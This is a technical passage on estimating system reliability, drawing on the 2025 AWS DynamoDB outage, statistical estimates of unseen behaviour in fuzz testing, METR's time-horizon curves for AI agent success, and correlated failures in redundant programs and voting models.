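Late on 19 October 2025, programs in Amazon Web Services' Northern Virginia region could no longer connect to DynamoDB, a database that many other AWS services depend on. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption* (2025) describes the cause in detail.

To connect to DynamoDB, a program first looks up the service's network address in DNS, the internet's address directory. A program called the Planner regularly writes a new plan for DynamoDB's entries. Three copies of another program, the Enactor, run independently in separate data-centre zones. Each can apply the latest plan, so a block diagram would show them as three redundant parts.

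The outage began when one Enactor checked that its plan was newer than the one in use and then was unusually delayed. During the delay, the Planner produced many newer plans, and a second Enactor applied one of them everywhere. The slow Enactor, whose check was now out of date, then overwrote DynamoDB's main entry with its old plan. The second Enactor's routine clean-up, which deletes plans that are many generations old, deleted this plan just after it came into use. That left DynamoDB's entry empty, and the inconsistency prevented every Enactor from applying another plan. Engineers had to repair it by hand and had restored all the DNS information by 2:25 a.m., more than two and a half hours after the outage began.

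A parts-based estimate would have badly understated the risk of this outage. If each Enactor failed one time in 1,000 and the failures were independent, all three would fail together one time in a billion. But the outage could happen while all three were working. If the slow Enactor had crashed instead, the other two would have carried on safely, and with only one Enactor the collision could not have occurred. The usual calculation, including the bounds in the University of Oslo textbook, assumes that a working part is never worse for the system than a failed one, which was false here.

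Traces of customers' requests wouldn't have revealed the problem either, because the Enactors work in the background. Fault injection had a better chance of revealing it, since an engineer could have delayed an Enactor on purpose. But the failure also required the old plan to arrive just before the clean-up, so most such experiments would probably not have triggered it.

Some of the later damage came from dependencies that tracing or fault injection could have found. Customers of Redshift, a data-analysis service, could not run queries in any AWS region if they used a common type of login, because Redshift looked up users' groups through a system in Northern Virginia. That system was a series part for those queries, but it was missing from the list of parts. An engineer in another region could have found this dependency by blocking calls to Northern Virginia.

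The type of injected fault matters, as AWS's support site shows. AWS had designed the site to bypass an account-checking system if that system failed to respond. During the outage the system did respond, but with invalid answers, so the site locked out legitimate users. An experiment that only switched the account-checking system off would have confirmed that the bypass worked without revealing this problem.

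Virtual servers were affected for much longer than the database. The program that manages Amazon's physical servers has to renew a lease on each one every few minutes, which requires DynamoDB. Many leases expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the program tried to renew so many that attempts timed out and went back into the queue. Engineers had no established procedure for this. They limited the incoming work and restarted parts of the system, and by 5:28 all the leases were in place. A backlog of network updates then caused further delays, and launches of new servers did not return fully to normal until 1:50 in the afternoon.

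A dependency graph with an arrow from server launches to DynamoDB would have been correct, but a model built on it would have predicted that launches would recover with the database, after about 2 hours and 40 minutes. The disruption lasted 14 hours. The backlog also caused health checks, a safety mechanism, to test new servers before their network settings had arrived and to remove healthy equipment from service. The Pragmatic Engineer's *how aws deals with a major outage* notes that AWS's summary did not explain why the outage took so long to resolve, so there may have been other causes.

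### Accidents without a failed part

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has long argued that accidents like this need a different kind of analysis. Leveson (2004), in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems*, accepts that models based on chains of events work well for physical failures in relatively simple systems. But accidents can also result from interactions between parts that are all working as specified. Fault trees tend to overlook these interactions because analysts start by asking which parts can fail.

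Leveson treats safety as a problem of control. The analyst identifies constraints that the system must satisfy, such as "an old plan must never replace a newer one", and examines whether anything enforces them under all conditions. In AWS's case, the Enactor checked only once, before the delays, so nothing enforced the constraint afterwards. An analyst could have noticed this without knowing how often any Enactor fails. According to the *STPA Primer*, a guide to the hazard analysis based on Leveson's theory, the method covers both accidents caused by failed parts and those caused by interactions.

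A defender of fault trees can reply that the analyst can treat an interaction as an event. The analyst can put "the directory entry becomes empty" above an AND gate with two inputs: an Enactor is delayed until its check is out of date, and a clean-up runs just after that Enactor applies the old plan. If, for illustration, such delays happened ten times a year and one in 200 coincided with a clean-up, the outage would happen once in 20 years on average. The analyst can also model the slow recovery, using a chain whose states include the queue's length.

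I think this reply is right about the mathematics, but it doesn't help much with prediction. Engineers have to think of an interaction before they can add it to the tree, and when they think of one like this, they will usually fix it rather than estimate its frequency. After the outage, for example, AWS switched off the Planner and the Enactors worldwide until it could correct the fault. The interactions that remain in a system are mostly ones that nobody has thought of. Leveson's approach can help analysts find more of them, but it doesn't estimate how often they will occur. Thomas, at MIT and Sandia National Laboratories, has given the approach a formal mathematical structure that makes the search more systematic.

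Counting outages avoids this difficulty because the count includes outages caused by interactions that no one foresaw. AWS's *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption and Related Impacts* describes an earlier outage of the same database in the same part of the United States, in September 2015, which also spread to other services. If these were the only two major DynamoDB outages there in ten years, the 95% confidence interval for the rate would run from one in about 40 years to one in about 17 months. That range is wide, and calculating it requires assuming that the rate stayed the same while AWS kept changing the system.

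## Fuzz testing and the estimate of behaviour not yet seen

A list of parts or failure modes inferred from a system's behaviour includes only those that have already affected that behaviour. A list compiled for DynamoDB before October 2025 would have lacked the collision between two Enactors. An engineer can't name the missing entries, but can sometimes estimate how often they will turn up.

The best-studied case is fuzz testing, in which a program called a fuzzer runs another program on many generated inputs and checks for crashes and other errors. Course slides from POSTECH (2025) trace the name to a storm in 1990, when noise on Barton Miller's dial-up line produced stray characters that kept crashing the programs on his workstation. Böhme (2018) reports in *STADS* that Google's fuzzing service was generating about 10 trillion inputs a day for more than 50 open-source programs. In the 1990s,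 researchers had expected testers never to get beyond 100 million runs without a failure.

### The Good-Turing estimate

Alan Turing and his assistant I. J. Good worked out the standard estimate while breaking the German navy's Enigma cipher, as The Fuzzing Book's *When To Stop Fuzzing* recounts. To apply it to a program, the tester sorts inputs by the behaviour they produce, such as the path they take through the code.

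Suppose the fuzzer has drawn $n$ inputs independently from one distribution, and $f_1$ behaviours have occurred exactly once. Pick one of the inputs and ask whether its behaviour would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. The answer is yes for exactly $f_1$ of the $n$ inputs. The next input should be about as likely to show something new, so

$$P(\text{new behaviour}) \approx \frac{f_1}{n} .$$

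The missing probability mass is the total probability of all behaviours still unseen after $n$ inputs. If behaviour $x$ has probability $p_x$, this mass averages $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^n$. The estimate $f_1/n$ averages $\sum_x p_x(1-p_x)^{n-1}$, which is the average missing mass after $n-1$ inputs. The estimate is therefore too high on average, by less than $1/n$.

With one million inputs and 40 behaviours seen exactly once, the estimate is 4 in 100,000, or about one new behaviour per 25,000 inputs. Its typical chance error is roughly $\sqrt{f_1+2f_2}/n$, where $n$ is the number of inputs and $f_1$ and $f_2$ are the numbers of behaviours seen exactly once and exactly twice. If $f_2$ is 20, the error is about 0.9 in 100,000.

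A guarantee that covers every possible distribution is much weaker. *Minimax Risk for Missing Mass Estimation* (2017) proves that the estimate's worst-case mean squared error lies between $0.6080/n$ and $0.6179/n$. For a million inputs, the typical error could therefore be as large as about 8 in 10,000, which is 20 times the estimate.

Relative errors can be large when very little is missing. Suppose a program has one behaviour with a probability of 1 in 10 million, and the fuzzer has seen all the others many times. After a million inputs, there is a 90% chance that the rare behaviour hasn't occurred, in which case the estimate is zero, although the true value is 1 in 10 million. There is a 9% chance that it has occurred once, in which case the estimate is 1 in a million, although every behaviour has been seen. The estimate is wrong in both cases, even though it is right on average. *Concentration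 inequalities in the infinite urn scheme for occupancy counts* (2014) notes that no estimator can guarantee a small relative error without assumptions about the distribution.

The formula also works on ordinary logs. In the earlier log of 10,000 requests to a retrying program, only one behaviour, success at the third attempt, occurred exactly once, so the chance that the next request produces a new behaviour is about 1 in 10,000. Failure at all three attempts would be a new behaviour, so this estimate agrees with the rough limit obtained from the log without the merging assumption.

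Lee and Böhme (2024), in *How Much is Unseen Depends Chiefly on Information About the Seen*, show that $f_1/n$ is the first term of an exact series. If each $f_k$ stands for the expected number of behaviours seen $k$ times, the expected missing mass is

$$\frac{f_1}{n} - \frac{f_2}{\binom{n}{2}} + \frac{f_3}{\binom{n}{3}} - \cdots$$

plus a remainder that shrinks exponentially as $n$ grows. Using the whole series removes nearly all the bias, but the bias was hardly the problem. In the example with a million inputs, the second term is only about 4 in 100 billion. Chance error matters far more, so Lee and Böhme used an evolutionary search to find other ways of combining the counts that reduce the total error.

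They tested this on six artificial distributions with 200 behaviours each. When the sample contained at least 200 inputs, the evolved formulas were more accurate than Good-Turing in 96% of runs. Their mean squared error was about 80% of Good-Turing's, so the typical error was only about a tenth smaller. Each formula takes about seven minutes to find.

### Counting the unseen species

Böhme's main idea was that a tester is in the same position as an ecologist who catches insects in a rainforest and wants to know how many species they haven't caught. Ecologists had worked on this problem for decades, and their formulas need little more than the number of species seen exactly once and the number seen exactly twice.

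One of them, Chao1, estimates the number of unseen species as

$$f_0 \approx \frac{f_1^2}{2f_2} .$$

Let $f_0$, $f_1$ and $f_2$ be the numbers of species seen zero, one and two times in a large sample. If species $x$ turns up $\lambda_x$ times on average, the expected values of $f_0$, $f_1$ and $2f_2$ are about $\sum e^{-\lambda_x}$, $\sum \lambda_x e^{-\lambda_x}$ and $\sum \lambda_x^2 e^{-\lambda_x}$. By the Cauchy-Schwarz inequality, the expected number of unseen species is at least about $E[f_1]^2/E[2f_2]$. Chao1, which estimates that number as $f_1^2/(2f_2)$, therefore gives a lower limit, and it is accurate if the rare species are about equally common. With 40 behaviours seen once and 20 seen twice, at least about 40 are missing, but there could be millions if each is rare enough.

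Böhme ran a fuzzer called AFL for a week on libjpeg-turbo, a library that reads images. After 12 hours and 63.6 million inputs, AFL had found 4,944 paths, 447 of them once and 70 twice. The chance that the next input would find a new path was therefore about 7 in a million, and Chao1 put the total at about 6,400 paths. After 24 hours and 124.8 million inputs, only 95 paths had occurred once. The chance of a new path had dropped to about 0.8 in a million, and the estimated total to about 5,200. By the end of the week AFL had found 5,392 paths, so the second estimate was already too low.

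In a larger trial, Böhme ran ten 100-hour campaigns on each of six programs. After one minute, the estimated total number of paths could be seven times too high or ten times too low. For four programs, the average error fell below 10% within 12 hours, and for the other two it took 48 hours. Böhme measured the error against each campaign's own figure at 100 hours, so some of this convergence was inevitable. For OpenSSL, a cryptography library, the estimated share of paths already found fell from 93% at 48 hours to 89% at 100 hours because the estimated total grew faster than the number found.

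### When a campaign has found no bug

The residual risk of a fuzzing campaign that has found no failures is the probability that the next input triggers a bug. Böhme treats a crash as a separate behaviour, even on a path that other inputs have taken without crashing. If no input has caused a crash, every possible crash is among the unseen behaviours, so the probability that the next input produces a new behaviour is an upper limit on the residual risk. This holds only if the fuzzer detects a bug when an input triggers one.

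The Good-Turing estimate is usually a loose limit, and counting failures gives a tighter one. The earlier formula for failure-free tests gives a limit of about $3/n$ at 95% confidence. For libjpeg-turbo after 24 hours, that would be 2.4 in 100 million, about a thirtieth of the Good-Turing figure. Böhme argues that using information about behaviours estimates residual risk more accurately than only counting failures. But most new paths are harmless, so a limit that treats all of them as possible bugs will exceed $3/n$ whenever more than three behaviours have occurred exactly once.

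The Good-Turing estimate is more useful when a program can fail without reporting an error, as when an image reader displays the wrong colours but doesn't crash. If people have checked an example of every known behaviour, $f_1/n$ estimates how often the program will do something that nobody has checked. The estimate also helps a tester decide whether to continue, because a count of zero failures doesn't show whether the fuzzer is still reaching new code or stopped doing so days ago.

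### When one input shows many new things

Fuzzers often record which blocks of code an input runs instead of its whole path. A single input can run thousands of blocks, so $f_1/n$ estimates the expected number of new blocks per input, which can be far higher than the probability of seeing any new block. *Dependency-aware Residual Risk Analysis* (Lee and Böhme, 2025) gives an example in which the 100th input is the first to enter a long branch of the program. The number of blocks seen once, $f_1$, rises from 4 to 1,021, and the estimate rises from 0.04 to 10.21, which can't be a probability because it is greater than 1.

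Their correction counts inputs instead of blocks. It counts an input if it ran at least one block that no other input ran, because that input would have been new to someone who had seen only the others. In the example, 3 of the 100 inputs qualify, so the estimate is 0.03. Ma and Chao, inspired by Chinese poems, had developed this method for samples in which species occur together. Lee and Böhme made it practical for fuzzing by grouping blocks that first appeared in the same input and deleting each block from its group when it appears again. The number of groups that still contain a block equals the number of inputs to count, so the fuzzer doesn't have to store a record of every input.

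They tested both estimates on eight programs, with 20 runs each, using a fuzzer that didn't adapt to what it found. To measure the true probability after $n$ inputs, they ran another $n$ and counted how many reached code that the first $n$ had not. One run on FreeType, a library that draws fonts, gave these counts:

| Time | Blocks seen once | Inputs with such a block | Later inputs that reached new code |
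|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 183 | 71 | 68 |
| 10 minutes | 207 | 55 | 52 |
| 1 hour | 200 | 57 | 61 |
| 6 hours | 254 | 51 | 47 |
| 24 hours | 425 | 59 | 58 |

Dividing each count by $n$ gives the two estimates and the measured probability. The corrected estimate is close to the measured probability throughout, while the original is about three times too high at first and seven times too high after a day.

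Across the eight programs, the corrected estimate's median error was about a fifth of the original's. The gain was largest for the database SQLite, where the average error fell from 8.5 times the true value to 0.14 times. The gain was small for the image library libpng, because blocks seen once rarely occurred together. Both estimates were inaccurate for libpcap, where new code was so rare that even the measured probability was uncertain.

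The correction can save a lot of testing. For FreeType, the chance of reaching new code fell to 1 in 10,000 after about 93 minutes on average. A tester who wanted to stop at that point would have stopped after 92 minutes using the corrected estimate and after 355 minutes using the original.

The corrected figure is still a loose limit on the chance of finding a bug. In four programs with bugs that the fuzzer could find within a day, the original estimate's average error was between 124 and 3,557 times the measured residual risk. The correction reduced this to between 39 and 348 times.

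### Fuzzers that adapt to what they find

Most modern fuzzers save any input that reaches new code and make later inputs by changing the saved ones. The argument behind Good-Turing then fails, because the next input comes from a different distribution than the earlier ones. The resulting error is called adaptive bias.

Suppose a fuzzer has run a million inputs, 40 behaviours have occurred once, and the latest input is the first to get past a check at the start of the program. The fuzzer saves that input and generates a tenth of its next inputs from it. If half of those show something new, the chance that the next input shows a new behaviour is at least 5%. The Good-Turing estimate is 41 in a million, more than 1,000 times too low. The $3/n$ limit on failures is no safer, because it also assumes that the next input resembles the earlier ones.

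Böhme's campaign on libjpeg-turbo had a similar jump. After nearly six hours, the number of paths seemed to be levelling off at about 3,000, but then AFL suddenly found many more. Böhme argued that the bias fades as discoveries become rarer, because the fuzzer then saves few new inputs. But Böhme, Liyanage and Wüstholz found in *Estimating Residual Risk in Greybox Fuzzing* (2021) that estimators designed for non-adaptive fuzzers substantially underestimate the risk. A tester who relies on these estimators might have to run a campaign orders of magnitude longer before the risk is as low as they estimate.

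Böhme and colleagues proposed two kinds of correction. The reset estimator counts only behaviours that have occurred exactly once since the fuzzer last saved an input, or since one of its last few saves. The mean local estimator makes a separate estimate for each saved input, using only the inputs derived from it, and averages the estimates, weighting each by how often the fuzzer picks that saved input.

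Lee and Böhme tested both on the same eight programs with an adaptive fuzzer. The reset estimator was too low by a factor of about 2,600 on average. Their formula for it divides the recent count by the number of all inputs so far, so the result is very small just after the fuzzer saves an input. The mean local estimator was too high by a factor of about 70, partly because saved inputs that the fuzzer hasn't yet modified get a high default value. Counting inputs instead of blocks reduced that factor to about 33, ranging from 2 for SQLite to nearly 700 for JsonCpp, a library that reads data files. An overestimate wastes testing time, which is better than false reassurance, but neither method is nearly as accurate as estimation can be without adaptation.

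Estimates of the total amount of reachable code have the same problem. *Evaluating Impact of Coverage Feedback on Estimators for Maximum Reachability in Fuzzing*, by Attanayake, Liyanage and colleagues, describes a proposal to delay the estimate until the number of pieces of code seen once equals the number seen twice, because adaptation should hardly matter by then. If all pieces were equally likely to occur, the number seen once couldn't fall below the number unseen after that point. In real programs the pieces are far from equally likely, so the proposal needs evidence. In February 2026 Attanayake and colleagues published a plan, with no results yet, to compare adaptive and random fuzzers on the same programs and to test the estimates on generated programs in which all the code is known to be reachable.

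### Other inputs and worse failures

Even a perfect estimate applies only to the distribution that the fuzzer samples. Böhme points out that a tester can draw inputs from the operational profile so that the estimate applies to ordinary use. Otherwise the tester needs to know how much the fuzzer's distribution differs from that of ordinary use. If no input is more than $c$ times as likely in use as in the test, the probability of an unseen behaviour in use is at most $c$ times the missing mass in the test. With $c = 1{,}000$, an estimate of 4 in 100,000 becomes a limit of 4%. If users can send inputs that the fuzzer can't generate, such as files above its size limit, no such $c$ exists and the test gives no limit.

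GitHub's *Bugs that survive the heat of continuous fuzzing* describes an audit that found 29 new vulnerabilities in December 2024 in GStreamer, a program for playing media files, which Google's service had fuzzed for years. The Good-Turing estimate could still have been very low, because a person reading the code isn't limited to the inputs that a fuzzer is likely to produce.

The estimate $f_1/n$ also doesn't account for severity. It is the same whether the next unseen path prints a slightly different error message or destroys the user's data. To estimate severity, a tester needs a measure of how bad each outcome is. *Risk Estimation in Differential Fuzzing via Extreme Value Theory* (2025) studies tests that measure how much a program's behaviour differs between similar inputs. It uses the statistics of extreme values to estimate the risk that further testing will reveal a larger difference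 than any so far. This works for a quantity that varies by degrees, but not for a crash that has never happened, because there are no smaller versions of the crash from which to extrapolate.

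## AI agents whose steps are inferred from how success falls with task length

Some failures can be studied on smaller tasks first. An AI agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a command line, to carry out tasks. A company can test one on jobs that take a person five minutes before trusting it with jobs that take a day. If a single uncorrected mistake ruins a job, the agent's steps are parts in series, and longer jobs have more of them. Nobody has a list of these steps, so researchers have tried to infer how they fail from how the agent's success rate falls as tasks get longer.

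### The time horizon

The main data come from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, used 170 tasks, many of them in software engineering, and defined each task's length as the time a skilled person needs for it. They ran agents on the same tasks and fitted a log-logistic curve to each agent's results:

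$$S(t) = \frac{1}{1+(t/h)^{\beta}} .$$

Here $S(t)$ is the probability of success on a task of length $t$, and $\beta$ determines how steeply that probability falls as $t$ increases. The 50% time horizon, $h$, is the task length at which the agent succeeds half the time. It measures task difficulty, not how long the agent works. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete.

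Kwa and colleagues found that the 50% horizon doubled about every seven months. The 80% horizons were four to six times shorter than the 50% ones, and they had too little data to measure horizons at 95%. Anyone who needs an agent to succeed 99% of the time therefore has to extrapolate.

### A half-life for agents

Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has a constant chance of failing in each minute of human time. Success then decays like a radioactive isotope, and the 50% horizon is its half-life:

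$$S(t) = 2^{-t/h}, \qquad t_p = h\,\frac{\ln p}{\ln 0.5} ,$$

where $t_p$ is the task length at which the agent succeeds with probability $p$. If the agent succeeds half the time at one hour, it reaches 80% at $0.322$ hours, or about 19 minutes, and 99% at $0.0145$ hours, or about 52 seconds. Doubling the length of a task squares the probability of success.

A chain of independent steps would produce this curve by the product law, but even a perfect fit would leave the number of steps unknown. Sixty one-minute steps that each fail 1.15% of the time give 50% success at one hour, and so do six ten-minute steps that each fail 10.9% of the time. The fit is also weak evidence for Ord's inference that agents recover poorly from mistakes, because an agent that made ten times as many mistakes and repaired nine in ten would have the same curve. Kwa and colleagues concluded from transcripts of agents'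 runs that models had become markedly better at adapting to mistakes.

People don't follow the constant-rate curve. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time on 1.5-hour tasks. A constant failure rate would then predict about 0.4% success on 12-hour tasks, but they succeeded more than 20% of the time. (Ord gives the prediction as 6.25%, which is the correct figure for 6 hours.) People may have corrected more of their mistakes, or the data may combine people of different ability.

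### Other models with the same horizon

Combining different tasks has the same effect as combining different people. Suppose half of all tasks are easy and half are hard, and an agent succeeds in 90% of its attempts at one-hour easy tasks and 10% of its attempts at one-hour hard ones. If the failure rate is constant within each kind, the average success rate at $t$ hours is $(0.9^t + 0.1^t)/2$. That is 50% at one hour and 41% at two, where a single constant failure rate would give 25%. The overall failure rate falls from 1.2 per hour at the start to about 0.11 after four hours, because almost all the attempts that have not failed by then are on easy tasks.

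Alenezi (2026), in *From Determinism to Delegation*, calculates that 20 steps with 95% success each give 36% overall. If every step must succeed, this is closer to a lower bound, because steps that tend to succeed together are more likely to all succeed than independent steps are. Alenezi calls it an upper bound because errors can cascade, but the first error already fails the task, so later errors can't lower the success rate.

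Repair can bend the curve the other way. Suppose the agent can tell when it has failed and can restart once from the beginning. The two attempts are then redundant parts. If each attempt has a constant failure rate and overall success at one hour is again 50%, the agent succeeds on 99% of tasks that take about five minutes but only 16% of two-hour tasks.

In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate after seeing METR's data fitted with the Weibull curve,

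$$S(t) = e^{-(t/s)^k} ,$$

where $s$ sets the time scale. The failure rate is constant if $k = 1$, falls if $k$ is smaller and rises if $k$ is larger. The fits gave values of about 0.6 for agents and 0.37 for people. METR's log-logistic curve fitted slightly better than the Weibull, but the two differed by a factor of 20 in their estimates of the 99% horizon. Ord concluded that such horizons are deeply uncertain.

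The following models all give 50% success at one hour:

| Model | 80% success at | 99% success at | Success at two hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Constant rate | 19 minutes | 52 seconds | 25% |
| Half easy, half hard tasks | 12 minutes | 30 seconds | 41% |
| One full second attempt | 29 minutes | 5 minutes | 16% |
| Weibull, $k = 0.6$ | 9 minutes | 3 seconds | 35% |
| Log-logistic, $\beta = 1$ | 15 minutes | 36 seconds | 33% |

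The 99% horizons of the constant-rate, Weibull and second-attempt models differ by a factor of about 100. Counting failures on short tasks would quickly narrow this range. In 200 different five-minute tasks, the constant-rate model predicts about 11 failures, the Weibull model 29 and the second-attempt model 2. Measuring a 99% horizon directly is harder. METR explains that it would take many more tasks, and that these would have to be very short, which would make them hard for people to design and time. Broken tasks would also matter more, since no agent can reach 99% on a suite in which 2% of the tasks are impossible.

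### What repeated runs reveal

A falling curve can't show whether the failure rate changes during a task. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves that any log-logistic curve with $\beta$ of at most 1 can come from a mixture of tasks with constant failure rates. For $\beta = 1$, suppose that the rate $\lambda$ varies across tasks with probability density $h e^{-\lambda h}$. Average success is then

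$$\int_0^\infty e^{-\lambda t}\, h e^{-\lambda h}\, d\lambda = \frac{h}{h+t} = \frac{1}{1+t/h} ,$$

which is exactly METR's curve. Tasks whose failure rates rise as they go on can produce it too, and the same is true of Weibull curves with $k$ below 1. Ord had mentioned the problem of mixed tasks in a footnote in 2025, and it undermines the later conclusion that failure rates decline within a task.

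Running the agent more than once on the same task supplies the missing information. If a task has a constant failure rate $\lambda$, two runs of length $t$ both succeed with probability $e^{-2\lambda t}$, which is also the probability that one run succeeds on a task twice as long with the same rate. The two probabilities stay equal when averaged over easy and hard tasks, provided that the mix is the same for short and long tasks. In the example with two kinds of task, the agent succeeds in both of two runs on 41% of one-hour tasks, and in a single run on 41% of two-hour tasks. Double successes on one-hour tasks would be rarer than single successes on two-hour tasks if failure rates fell during tasks, and more common if they rose.

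METR's results suggest rising rates. On tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, near its horizon, an agent using GPT-5 always succeeded on about a third, always failed on about a third and had mixed results on the rest. If every run had an even chance of success, six runs (METR's usual number) would all have the same result on only 3% of tasks. The mixture of constant rates that produces METR's curve with $\beta = 1$ would give agreement on about 29%, far below the observed two-thirds. Zhao also cites an October 2026 analysis by Merlet Echavarría, in which the 50% horizon for four successes in four runs was 2.3 to 2.4 times shorter than the horizon for success in a single run. Constant rates would make it four times shorter.

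Runs launched together can also agree because they share a cause, such as a faulty server, so Zhao also compared runs from different batches. In this comparison, the 95% intervals for all five of the most capable models in METR's older data excluded constant and falling rates. In the newer data, this held for three of the five models with enough runs. But when Zhao compared all runs in the newer data and kept only tasks whose length METR had measured by timing people, the result disappeared for all ten of the most capable models. No model's interval in the main analyses showed a falling rate.

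A rising rate could mean that errors compound during a task, or that the agent repairs its mistakes on short tasks but runs out of chances to do so on long ones, as in the second-attempt model. It could also mean that the difficulty of tasks grows faster than the time people need to complete them. METR's data can't be used to distinguish these explanations because each task has only one length. Zhao suggests running agents repeatedly on the same task, cut off at several points, and injecting errors to see whether the agents recover.

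### Human time as a measure of difficulty

All these models assume that each extra minute of human time adds the same risk that an agent fails. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, checked how difficulty relates to human time, using 228 tasks and 26 AI models. Difficulty hardly changed between 2 and 30 minutes, then rose steadily with the logarithm of time. With a constant failure rate and a one-hour half-life, success would fall from 98% at 2 minutes to 71% at 30 minutes.

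The human times are uncertain. METR averages successful attempts, and for some tasks it relies on experts' guesses. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that including people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28% to 47%. A systematic error as large as the typical difference between people would shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. With an error that large, the 52 seconds calculated above could be anywhere from 23 seconds to two minutes, even if the constant-rate curve were correct. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation, so the trend is much better established than the horizons.

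METR (2026) noted that even its enlarged suite had few tasks that the latest models couldn't do, and by May it was warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) was METR's next update, published in November. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the update adds much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some abilities kept improving exponentially, but METR's staff found none of the model-designed evaluations useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

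Horizons also depend on the type of task, and METR expects them to vary by several orders of magnitude across economically valuable tasks. Suppose an agent succeeds at 80% of three-hour tasks of one kind and at 25% of three-hour tasks of another. If both kinds had constant failure rates, the agent's half-life would be 9.3 hours for the first and 1.5 hours for the second, so a single horizon would be badly wrong for both.

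*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, an essay on data that OpenAI and Google have released about their own use of AI, argues that forecasts based on METR's chart greatly overestimate what agents can do in real research. It finds that the length of task at which agents used inside OpenAI succeed 80% of the time grew much more slowly between June and October than those forecasts implied. Researchers may give agents harder tasks as the agents improve, which would hide some of the progress. OpenAI's own counts are still better evidence for predicting failures there, because they come from the tasks its staff actually assign.

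### Two kinds of reliability claim

Researchers disagree about how much of classical reliability engineering carries over to agents. Pan, Hong and Xie (2026), in *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems*, keep the classical definition of reliability but acknowledge that failure has no agreed definition and that companies rarely record exposure, meaning the number of tasks, hours or tool calls over which failures occurred. Without exposure, a list of incidents doesn't give a failure rate.

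Pan and colleagues accept a reliability claim only if it comes with a definition of failure, a description of the conditions of use and documented evidence about the exact configuration. For example, a company might claim that one version of an agent, with particular tools and permissions, fails on fewer than 1% of a specified kind of request. About 300 independent test requests without a failure would support this claim at 95% confidence. If the company changed the prompt or a tool, it would have to retest whatever the change affected. An agent that updates itself would need new evidence after every update it keeps.

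Pan and colleagues count a correct answer as a failure if the agent reached it by unsound reasoning. They don't count it as a failure when the agent recognises that it lacks support for an answer and asks a person to take over. Suppose an agent answers 900 of 1,000 requests correctly, 50 of them through unsound reasoning, answers 40 wrongly and rightly hands over 60. Its failure rate is 4% if only wrong answers count, 10% if everything except a correct answer counts, and 9% under their definition. Using their definition also requires someone to judge the agent's reasoning, which may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

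*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) also draws on aviation and nuclear engineering, but measures twelve quantities instead of a single failure probability. These cover consistency between runs, robustness to changed conditions, how well the agent predicts its own failures, and safety. In tests of 15 models on two benchmarks, recent gains in capability had brought only small improvements in reliability by these measures. This approach justifies reporting a profile of scores on specified tasks, which users can weight according to their needs.

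These scores are deliberately separate from accuracy. If an agent succeeds in a share $\hat p$ of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency is $(2\hat p - 1)^2$, so an agent that always fails scores as well as one that always succeeds. Robustness to faults is accuracy with injected faults divided by ordinary accuracy, capped at 1, so an agent that solves 20% of tasks both with and without faults scores 1. Rabanser and colleagues leave safety out of the overall score because an average could hide a small chance of catastrophe.

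A good profile therefore doesn't imply a low failure probability. Suppose agent A always solves the same 90% of tasks and never solves the rest, while agent B solves each task in 90% of its runs. Both fail on 10% of randomly drawn requests, but with many runs, A's outcome consistency is 1 and B's is 0.64. Someone who gives an agent one attempt at each request needs the failure probability, the kind of figure Pan and colleagues ask for. Someone who can recognise a failure and try again also needs to know the consistency, and will prefer B despite its lower score. If B's runs are independent, a second attempt reduces its failure probability to 1%, while A's stays at 10%.

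## Language models that vote or check one another

Retrying doesn't help an agent that fails the same tasks every time, so developers often add another model to check its work or vote with it. They know how the models are connected because they wrote the program that passes answers between them. But the value of redundancy depends on how often the models fail on the same request, which developers usually don't know.

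Suppose three models each fail on 10% of requests, and the system fails when at least two of them fail. If the failures are independent, the system's failure probability is

$$3 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.9 + 0.1^3 = 0.028 .$$

If the models always fail together, the system fails on 10% of requests, the same as one model alone. But it can fail on up to 15%, because a system failure takes at least two model failures and the three models produce an average of 0.3 failures per request. The system reaches 15% if each pair fails together on 5% of requests and there are no other failures. If no two models ever fail on the same request, the system never fails. The individual failure rates therefore show only that the system's failure rate is between 0 and 15%.

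### Programs written separately

Software engineers had the same problem with N-version programming, the scheme Butler and Finelli considered in which separately written programs vote. *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether such programs fail independently. In the experiment, 27 students at two American universities each wrote a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were not to discuss the project with one another, and each program had to pass 200 random tests.

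Knight and Leveson then ran a million more tests. Six programs never failed, and the worst failed on fewer than 1% of the tests. If the programs had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 tests. They did so on 1,255, and on two of those, eight programs failed at once. One program from the University of California at Irvine failed on 936 tests, including all 323 on which one University of Virginia program failed. If those two programs had failed independently, the expected number of shared failures would have been 0.3.

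The students could have made the same mistakes without copying. Four assumed that comparing the cosines of two angles is as good as comparing the angles, which isn't true at limited precision. More than one forgot that three points can lie on a line in two different orders. When asked which parts of the problem were hardest, the students gave surprisingly similar answers.

Eckhardt and Lee (1985), in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, had already shown why this matters. Let $\theta(x)$ be the share of all the programmers one might hire whose program would fail on input $x$. Two programmers picked at random both fail on $x$ with probability $\theta(x)^2$. Averaged over the inputs, this is

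$$E[\theta^2] = (E[\theta])^2 + \operatorname{Var}(\theta) .$$

If failures were independent, there would be only the first term. The variance is zero only if every input is equally hard, so in practice we can expect separately written programs to fail together more often than independence predicts. The same happened with the water-supply pumps when some demands were heavier than others.

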